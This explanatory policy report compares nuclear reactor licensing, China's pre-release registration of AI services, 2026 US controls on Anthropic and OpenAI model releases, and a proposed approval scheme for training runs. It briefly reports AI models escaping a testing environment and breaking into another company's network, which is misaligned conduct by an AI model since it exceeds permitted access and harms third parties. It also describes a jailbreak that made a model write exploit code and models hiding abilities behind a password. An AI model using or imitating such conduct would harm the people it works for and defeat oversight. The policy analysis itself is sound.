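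The timing of the collapse suggests that demand and finance caused it. According to Davis's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (2019), electricity use fell unexpectedly in 1974, just as inflation made it harder for utilities to borrow. By the end of September they had postponed 70 reactors and canceled nine. Yet licensing was getting faster. The AEC issued 13 operating licences in ten months that year and said it had cut the wait for a construction permit to 19 months. (Ehrlich's average of 31 months for 1974 is probably higher because it includes applications from the backlog.) Utilities had also ordered the most reactors in 1972 and 1973, when reviews averaged almost three years, so long reviews evidently did not deter them while they expected demand to keep growing.

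The decline began before the Three Mile Island accident. Companies canceled 40 orders in the four years before it, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) lists a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system as one of five main causes, along with demand, finance, construction problems and doubts about nuclear power's future.

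Some of these causes multiply each other's effects. Suppose a company has borrowed $1 billion for a half-built plant and a regulator delays construction by a year. The delay costs $50 million in interest at 5%, and $100 million at 10%. There is no correct way to divide responsibility for the extra $50 million between the regulator and the lender.

Weak demand and expensive credit best explain why reactor orders collapsed so suddenly. Regulation very likely helped make each plant more expensive, mainly by requiring extra equipment and redesign rather than by causing delays. Ehrlich estimates that even an 18-month delay added only about 7% to the cost of the electricity. These studies don't show how many orders would have come back in the 1980s if plants had been cheaper.

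### The attempts to speed it up

Politicians have pressed for faster reviews since at least 1973, when President Nixon asked the Atomic Energy Commission to cut the total time for a new plant from about ten years to six. Standard designs were the most promising way to speed up reviews. When four power stations shared one design, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) safety review took 2.5 years of staff time per application instead of 10. But standardizing meant freezing the design while the NRC still listed more than 100 unresolved safety issues.

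Adding reviewers was difficult. In the early 2000s Congress raised the NRC's budget by two thirds to prepare for a wave of applications, according to the Innovation Reform Project (2026), a group that studies energy policy. The applications never came, and the agency shrank again.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 again tried to build up the NRC's capacity. It helps the NRC recruit and keep staff, gives it more budget flexibility, and requires its reviews to be more timely and predictable. President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which requires the NRC to adopt rules that give it at most 18 months to decide whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may keep running. These deadlines can be paused only for a failure by the applicant, according to Mondaq's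 *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

The order enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC may collect. A late decision costs the agency money, but the company still has to wait for it, so the penalty is milder than a rule that lets projects go ahead when time runs out. The cap still gives reviewers a reason to stop asking questions. The same order also directs the agency to cut staff, whereas the FDA got more reviewers in return for its deadlines.

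Reviews have become much faster. The NRC began reviewing the Tennessee Valley Authority's application for a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River in July 2025 and approved construction in September 2026. The review took 14 months, four fewer than planned, according to *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The average review in 1968 also took 14 months. In November 2026 the agency approved four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, the first permit for such a design in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). This was the NRC's third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year.

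These are construction permits, and each plant still needs an operating licence. Clinch River also had a head start because the NRC had approved the site in 2019. Nobody will know for years whether the quicker reviews missed anything important. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, the Innovation Reform Project finds real gains in efficiency but warns that further changes could damage the agency's independence and the public's confidence in it. A permit also does not guarantee that a plant will be built. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over* that Dow said it had not yet decided to build.

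### Reactors and AI models compared

The AEC's main difficulty in the 1960s was that companies wanted approval for reactors far larger than any that engineers had experience with, and small-scale tests were an unreliable guide to how the large ones would fail. Anyone licensing frontier AI would face a similar problem. The AEC coped by requiring several independent layers of protection. For AI, it is less clear what the layers would be, or whether they would fail independently.

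If a plant takes six years to build, a 14-month wait like Clinch River's slows building by about 16%. The same wait could slow an AI developer with a 12-month development cycle by as much as 54%.

Licensing is unlikely to stop AI companies from developing new models the way it supposedly stopped utilities from ordering reactors. Utilities stopped ordering reactors when they no longer needed the power, and those that did need it could burn coal. AI companies have growing demand and no comparable substitute for a better model, so more of them would accept a long review or lobby to shorten it.

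That lobbying could succeed without any change in the basic law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has kept its standard of adequate protection while average reviews lengthened from 7 months to 39 and recent ones fell to 14. Court rulings, accidents, staff numbers and presidents changed the pace. People who want an AI licence to slow development over the long term would therefore have to protect the regulator's budget and independence as well as pass the law. Slow reactor licensing survived for decades partly because few companies were waiting for a permit after the 1970s. Pressure for faster reviews returned when electricity demand began growing again, and the White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) lists artificial intelligence among the industries that need the power.

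## China's registration of AI services before public release

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register chatbots and similar services with the government before offering them to the public. The country's internet regulator has been completing about 50 registrations a month. The system shows that a government can screen language models before release on a large scale, although the regulator mostly checks their output.

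### Which services need approval

The rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they do not cover internal research and use. A company can therefore train a model and use it internally without registering it under the Measures.

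Article 17 requires any service that has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilize people socially to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. These phrases are vague enough to cover almost any public chatbot. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), regulators extended the filing requirement in stages, from algorithms that recommend content to AI-generated images, video and voice, and then to large language models.

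China's registration procedure works as a licence in practice, although its Chinese name, *beian*, means putting something on record and sounds like a notice rule. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as a formal review that a model must pass before release, and a company whose filing is incomplete has to wait.

A company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the filing is complete once the national Cyberspace Administration has accepted it. A product that only calls a registered model over the internet, such as a travel app with another company's chatbot inside it, still needs to be registered, but the process is lighter and the local office handles it itself. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026), writing about enforcement cases in *企业AI备案了吗？*, warn that companies often give too little thought to whether they can launch as soon as they have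 connected a model.

### What an applicant has to test

The tests are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. The standard is formally a recommendation, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers* calls it the de facto benchmark for registering a large model. Its main numerical requirements are these:

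| What is checked | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
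| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern politics and public order, beginning with incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include stolen trade secrets, defamation, breaches of privacy and, for sensitive uses such as medical advice, answers that are badly wrong or useless. The question bank needs monthly updates and must include at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others.

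The last test in the table stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse political questions. A general-purpose model must answer questions on subjects that include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Its answers must also be acceptable, which is harder to achieve than refusal.

Some of the requirements concern security more than content. Developers must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior), audit the software they build on, and keep the computers that train a model separate from those that serve its users. They also need a procedure for reassessing the service after an important update.

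The drug and reactor regulators never had a pass mark this simple. A developer can run all the tests before it applies and know roughly whether it will pass, though opinions may differ on what counts as a bad answer. But the same method would be unsafe for rarer and worse dangers, because a chatbot can pass while giving a bad answer to 1 in 10 of the risky questions. That rate may be tolerable for insults or factual errors, but not for usable instructions for a biological weapon.

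It is also unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. In an introduction to their translation, CSET's editors doubt that its tougher provisions can be enforced, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in China. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, so the leading applicants had a say in the tests they would face.

### The record since 2023

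Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public on August 31, 2023, 16 days after the Measures took effect. Hogue-Spears, in *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, cites this as evidence that published requirements let a well-prepared company move quickly. But the full wait was longer than 16 days, because Baidu had unveiled Ernie Bot in March and most people could not use it for five months while the government was finishing the rules.

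Registrations have since grown quickly. The totals below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and, for 2026, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 2024 figures are the 2025 totals minus the 2025 additions.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Products registered locally |
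|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The national regulator completed an average of 37 filings a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Local registration, the lighter route, is growing faster. In September and October, local offices registered 224 products, while the national regulator completed 133 filings.

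These are counts of services, and only a few of them are frontier models. Many companies register a specialized model for a single industry, and one developer can register several services. The total is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly officials could examine the few models that might be dangerous.

Local offices probably help the system handle these numbers. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) puts the capital's registered models at over 200 in January, about 30% of the national total. Shanghai had reached 211 services by August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). The American agencies that regulate drugs and reactors have no comparable local offices to receive applications.

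There are no good public figures on waiting times. The Cyberspace Administration publishes which services have completed the process but not when companies applied, so outsiders can't calculate an average wait. The number of completions can grow whether waits are short or there is a long queue.

Apple's wait for approval is the best-known long one. The company launched Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers, in the United States in October 2024, but won approval in China only in July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). It will reportedly offer the service there with Baidu and Alibaba. The regulator may not have caused all of the gap of more than 20 months, because Apple also had to find Chinese partners and adapt its product. Apple is also not a typical applicant, since it is an American company that applied during a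 trade conflict.

Refusals are just as hard to count, because the notices don't list them. Officials may reject applications, or they may keep asking for changes until the company complies or gives up. Some companies presumably never apply. Readers can't tell from a list of successful applications whether the regulator is lenient or whether it is strict and applicants know what to expect.

### Did registration slow frontier development?

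China's registration requirement probably does not slow frontier AI development by much. It applies before public release, so research can largely continue, and a company can prepare its filing while it finishes the product.

Later versions may face even less delay. Under the standard, companies should do their own reassessment after an important update. In September and October 2026, the regulator completed 133 new filings but recorded a change to only one existing filing. Chinese companies update their models far more often than that, so either most updates go ahead without a change to the filing or companies file their new models as new services. The first seems more likely for routine updates, in which case the main delay falls on a company's first product.

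Recent releases suggest the same. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Hogue-Spears places near the top on coding and agent tasks. *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that Kimi K3 and an earlier model from the company Z.ai both seem to have come out without close scrutiny. The Measures regulate services to the public in China, and it is unclear whether publishing a model's weights for anyone to download counts as one.

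Chinese developers trail the leading American ones, but a shortage of advanced chips is a more convincing explanation for the gap than registration. American export controls began to restrict their supply of chips in October 2022, ten months before the Measures took effect. The shortage limits what a company can train and how many experiments it can run, whereas registration limits what it can offer to the Chinese public. If registration were the main obstacle, companies would have much better models than the ones they have released, and would be using them to speed up their research. There is little outward sign of this, though a company could hide it.

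Registration could still have affected the pace of development indirectly. Filtering data and writing test questions takes up staff time, and companies earn nothing from a product while its release is delayed. On the other hand, a requirement that is hard for foreign companies to meet protects Chinese companies from competition, which may have left them with more money for research. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, and the net result could even be slightly faster development in China.

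### Could the same gate catch catastrophic risks?

The 31 listed risks do not include a model's ability to break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. The government does not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities, according to ChinaTalk. Antipov (2026) writes in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a report on Chinese AI, that only nine of 857 model releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Some developers may have run private tests, but outsiders cannot check them.

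Official interest in these dangers has grown. In September 2025 China issued the second version of its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which names loss of control as a risk and calls for "circuit breakers" under human authority. Legislators then amended the Cybersecurity Law, and its new Article 20 directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment" (quoted in *Boiling the Frog*, 2026). This provision would need detailed rules before it changed what an applicant has to do. In July 2026 Chinese authorities were also building a safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as the concerns behind it.

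AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports from November, describes planned standards that would apply to AI systems from development onward. The reports give no timetable. If binding, the standards could apply to models before release, when the 2023 Measures do not.

Hogue-Spears argues that China could add tests for dangerous abilities without a new legal theory. Regulators would have to define which models trigger the extra review and what evidence developers must file, and could then attach access conditions to the registration. The legal argument is persuasive, but running the tests would be harder, because testers must find out what a model can do when a skilled person pushes it, and a fixed set of questions is poorly suited to that. One ChinaTalk writer says that everyone with the technical expertise to brief the government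 also has a stake in the AI race.

Informal control may matter more than the written rules. Developers keep in regular contact with regulators, and guests on ChinaTalk's podcast discussed why releasing a frontier model without warning officials would be "very bold and self-destructive behavior". ChinaTalk's writers disagree about what will happen when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Three of them put the chance that it will be released with minimal intervention at 20%, 35% and 45%.

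Separately from registration, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, with simplified licensing for open-source exports. Less than a week later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had won approval for global use of their models, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). The proposal is mainly an attempt to keep valuable technology from rivals, but it could delay open-weight releases more than the 2023 registration requirement has.

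## The US government's control of model releases in 2026

In June 2026, two American companies could not fully release their best models until the government was satisfied. Congress had passed no licensing law and officials had published no standard, whereas Chinese developers can read the test they have to pass.

### A voluntary system

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided on its own to keep the model from the public and give it to selected partners, such as banks and big technology companies, for defensive work. By June 2 it had added another 150 organizations, Fortune (2026) reported.

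Mythos changed minds in the White House, which had promised to free AI companies from government constraints. By early May officials were "preparing to become a gatekeeper" for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models before release. Officials then argued for weeks about how strict an executive order should be. An early draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the White House dropped it in May.

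President Trump signed the milder version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials had 60 days to build a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. Press reports often place it later, in the 30 days before public release.

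Trump added that nothing in that section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section of the order and leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

### The recall of Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its launch (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters, in the Miami Herald).

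In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

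Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown identifies in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

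The department sends such "is informed" letters fairly regularly. It has used them to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown sees several legal weaknesses in the letter. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. Lutnick had also turned a rule about particular countries into a requirement for every foreigner.

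A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter whether the department had skipped the public notice and consultation between agencies that the 2018 law requires (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that when it repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tried could produce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

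Anthropic's models returned in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

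According to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the June 30 letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for government research.

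Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gave no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments bound only Anthropic, so other developers still did not know what the government expected of them.

### GPT-5.6 and the length of the delays

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first, though OpenAI never received a legal order. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

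OpenAI complied on June 26, the day it had planned to release the model to everyone. About 20 organizations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making the arrangement a long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer networks.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. By July 7 OpenAI had what a source called a green light, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model on July 9. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (2026). Altman expected the next review to go more smoothly.

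The dates give these delays:

| Model and users | Access stopped or withheld | Access allowed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, general public | June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| Mythos 5, first approved organizations | June 12 | June 26 | 14 |
| Mythos 5, end of all export controls | June 12 | June 30 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6, general public | June 26 | July 9 | 13 |

The figure for GPT-5.6 is the least certain, because some of OpenAI's changes might have delayed a full launch anyway. None of the government's demands made a developer's next model wait for the current one to go on sale. If they had, a 19-day delay would have lengthened a 12-month cycle by about 5%, and a 13-day delay by about 4%.

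### The August framework and the September accord

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline, but it would not publish the framework, even though the order classified only the tests and the threshold. An official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework in Washington with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune reported that smaller developers did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. On September 9, a coalition was still asking Trump to release the text, in a letter posted by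 the AI policy group ARI (2026).

Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people briefed on the White House meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Officials from several agencies share the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

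The framework doesn't cover models with published weights. This is an odd gap for a security measure, because developers can't switch those models off the way Anthropic switched off Fable.

On September 29 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they accepted voluntary standards for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits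 Times, 2026).

An auditor might discover that a company is taking serious risks with an unreleased model, which the June measures could easily have missed. But the accord is voluntary, so the company doesn't need the auditor's approval for any step in development.

### Security measure or secret licence?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. In its view, the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without authority from Congress and mostly in secret. It worries that a president could show favoritism, for example by making one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other party's, or by holding back one company's model while clearing a rival's. These examples are hypothetical, but the suspicion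 is understandable because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

The administration denies that it licenses anything. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official told Axios shortly before the release of GPT-5.6, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official called the tests and meetings voluntary and pointed to the disclaimer in the June order.

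This account is wrong about the 18 days of export controls on Anthropic, when the company needed a licence in the strictest sense to serve any foreign user. It is formally right about OpenAI, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight and had good reason to treat a request as an order. Lutnick also reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the controls on Anthropic, so fear can't explain all of its cooperation.

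The security threat was real. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model behind safeguards, so a reliable way around them could have given those abilities to anyone. When officials saw the Amazon report, they could not be sure how broadly the technique would work. According to Axios, they also say Anthropic did not respond seriously to the warning. In a letter of August 3, five senators who criticized the process accepted that the concerns may have been real (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

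The case for such a long and broad restriction is weaker. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and anyone with access to the older models could test Anthropic's claim that they produced the same exploit. Lutnick's rule was also poorly matched to the danger, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The company had an obvious interest in making this argument, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. On the public evidence, suspending access for a few days to check the report looks reasonable, but 18 days looks excessive.

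The government's secrecy is harder to defend than its decision to intervene, because it could have kept the technical details classified and still told companies what standard they had to meet, who would decide and how to appeal. Many of its critics do not object to the government having the power to intervene. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review, and Anthropic wants the government to have a statutory power to block unsafe releases. Senators have introduced several bills since June, one of which would make the NSA's early access compulsory.

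The five senators also argued that developers who cannot predict the government's decisions may delay releases or move resources away from frontier work. They feared that customers would switch to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order. If they are right, an unpredictable licence could slow American companies by more than the waiting times in the table and drive their users to competitors.

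### Models inside the companies

Neither the June order nor the August framework requires a company to get permission to train a model or use it internally. The export controls came closest to restricting internal use, because under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees legally needed a licence to use the company's new models, while their American colleagues did not.

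The August framework may also restrict some internal use. According to Axios, "employees" would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, and detailed logs would record who used it. It is unclear whether these are the developer's employees or the government's. The June order called for protection against insiders while the government has access, which suggests they are the government's. Even if the rule covers developers, it would apply only to companies that had volunteered, and only for a month near the end of a project. Officials asked for models as close to release as possible, so a developer's staff could have used a model for months before the government saw it.

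This is a serious gap in any plan to slow AI by controlling releases. A developer could use an unreleased model, far stronger than anything on sale, to build the next one without ever facing a review. The public would see fewer new models and might conclude that progress had slowed.

Blocking a release could speed up research a little. A company that can't sell its new model may be able to give its researchers chips that would otherwise have served customers. The AI Futures Project's moratorium would instead reserve all compute for customers. Delays of two or three weeks are also far too short for lost sales to hold back research.

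An unreleased model can also do damage directly. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents, according to Forlini. A rule about public release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during an internal test.

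A release gate can still give defenders a head start, which was closer to the administration's goal. For 13 days, approved organizations could use GPT-5.6 to look for weaknesses in their own systems before most attackers had access to it. This helps even if research continues at full speed, although the many defenders who were not approved also had to wait.

Officials could try to use existing law to regulate more of the companies' internal work. Mayer Brown notes that, under a broad reading of the June 12 letter, a company might need a licence before foreign employees could develop or maintain its AI infrastructure. That would disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers, but one staffed entirely by Americans could still train and use any model.

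## A published scheme with gates before training and release

The US government's measures in 2026 left companies free to train new models and use them internally. A full licence would cover both activities. The most detailed public plan for such a licence is *Certified Safe*, which Cole Salvador published in August 2024 as a Harvard undergraduate.

Salvador took most of the design from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve each new type of aircraft before a manufacturer can sell it. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on what the aircraft has to do and how to test it. The manufacturer then tests prototypes while the FAA checks the results. Salvador admires the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and mid-2024. But a manufacturer can mislead the FAA. In 2014 Boeing persuaded it to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX,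 and the company hid what it knew about unsafe systems. Two of the aircraft later crashed abroad, so the American figures don't include those deaths.

### One training run from start to finish

Suppose a company regulated by a hypothetical agency in the Department of Energy wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. While still designing the model, the company discusses the project informally with the agency, then reports how much compute it plans to use. It needs permission because the run is three times Salvador's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The count includes both pretraining and fine-tuning (later training that adapts a model to a particular use). No known model had passed the threshold when Salvador wrote. A smaller run can normally go ahead without permission, though the agency may review one that falls just short of the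 threshold or has an unusual design.

The agency appoints a board of outside experts and senior inspectors to decide on the project. The company has to send the board:

- the model's full design, its training data and its planned uses;
- a timetable showing how many operations each stage of training will take;
- predictions of how well the model will do on tests at each checkpoint, with margins of error and the reasoning behind them;
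- safety measures for dangers that could arise during training, strong enough to cope if the model turns out somewhat more capable than expected;
- proof that the data centers, staff accounts and software are secure enough to keep such a model from thieves.

The predictions matter most because they determine how strict the other measures must be. A company that predicts too much pays for protection it doesn't need, and one that predicts too little risks an interruption later. If the board cannot verify the predictions, it will probably refuse approval, and the company cannot start training. *Certified Safe* describes no deadline for this decision and no appeal, so the company also cannot start if the board never answers.

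Suppose the board agrees and training takes four months. Inspectors visit, and the company tests the model at each checkpoint. It had predicted that the model would score 50 to 60% on a test of hacking skill a third of the way through training, but the model scores 75%. The company now has to revise its later predictions, and if they rise a lot, the agency can demand stronger security. The board can also halt the run, and might do so if the model already matched the best models in the world with two thirds of its training to go, or if it would not have approved the run based on the new predictions.

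The agency and the company use the same four months to settle what the finished model must do. The agency writes most of the certification basis, a list of requirements, and the company writes a plan for testing each one. Aviation requirements can be exact. Emergency lights, for example, must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual aircraft designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. If checkpoint tests showed that an AI model could browse the web by itself, the agency might add a condition requiring the model to obey websites' rules for automated visitors. Formal testing can't begin until the agency has verified the list, the plan and the final model.

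The company then runs the tests, trying to bring out the model's worst behavior with whatever techniques future users would have. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a secret selection of the tests and may add private ones. If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, change the model or ask to release it for a narrower use. A model too risky for the public might still be acceptable for a few vetted laboratories. The company may prefer the narrower use because changing the model means repeating a large share of the tests.

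If the board is satisfied, the company receives a card listing the permitted uses. Every other use is illegal, even inside the company. This makes the scheme much stricter than an ordinary release gate, because the company's researchers may not use the new model to help build its successor until the agency has certified the new model for internal use.

A certificate does not expire, but the agency and the company keep testing the model as new techniques appear. The company reports harmful incidents, and inspectors check that the safeguards are still in place. The company must tell the agency before retraining the model to fix a safety problem, though it can usually keep the service running. The agency can fine a company that breaks the rules, or suspend or revoke its certificate.

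### Five problems without full answers

Salvador grades twelve possible difficulties and considers five of them "deep", meaning that approval regulation cannot succeed without much more work on them.

A company could secretly use a model that the agency had not certified. It might copy the model as soon as training ended and give it to its engineers, or it might get one version certified and release another. Researchers have shown that a developer can make a model hide its abilities unless the user enters a password. Salvador's answers include checks built into chips, identity numbers for models, and rewards and protection for employees who report violations. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, for example, came out after an employee defied supervisors and told regulators. A company that needs future approvals also has a reason to be honest, but that reason is weakest when the company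 thinks it is close to an extremely valuable advance, which is also when secret use would be most dangerous.

Two more problems are that the agency may be unable to write requirements that cover every serious danger, and that companies may be unable to show that a model meets them. Salvador mainly wants governments and companies to start the necessary research early. The agency could also begin with broad principles and add exact rules as it learns. It could ask for public comments, which exposed several loopholes in the 2022 export controls on chips.

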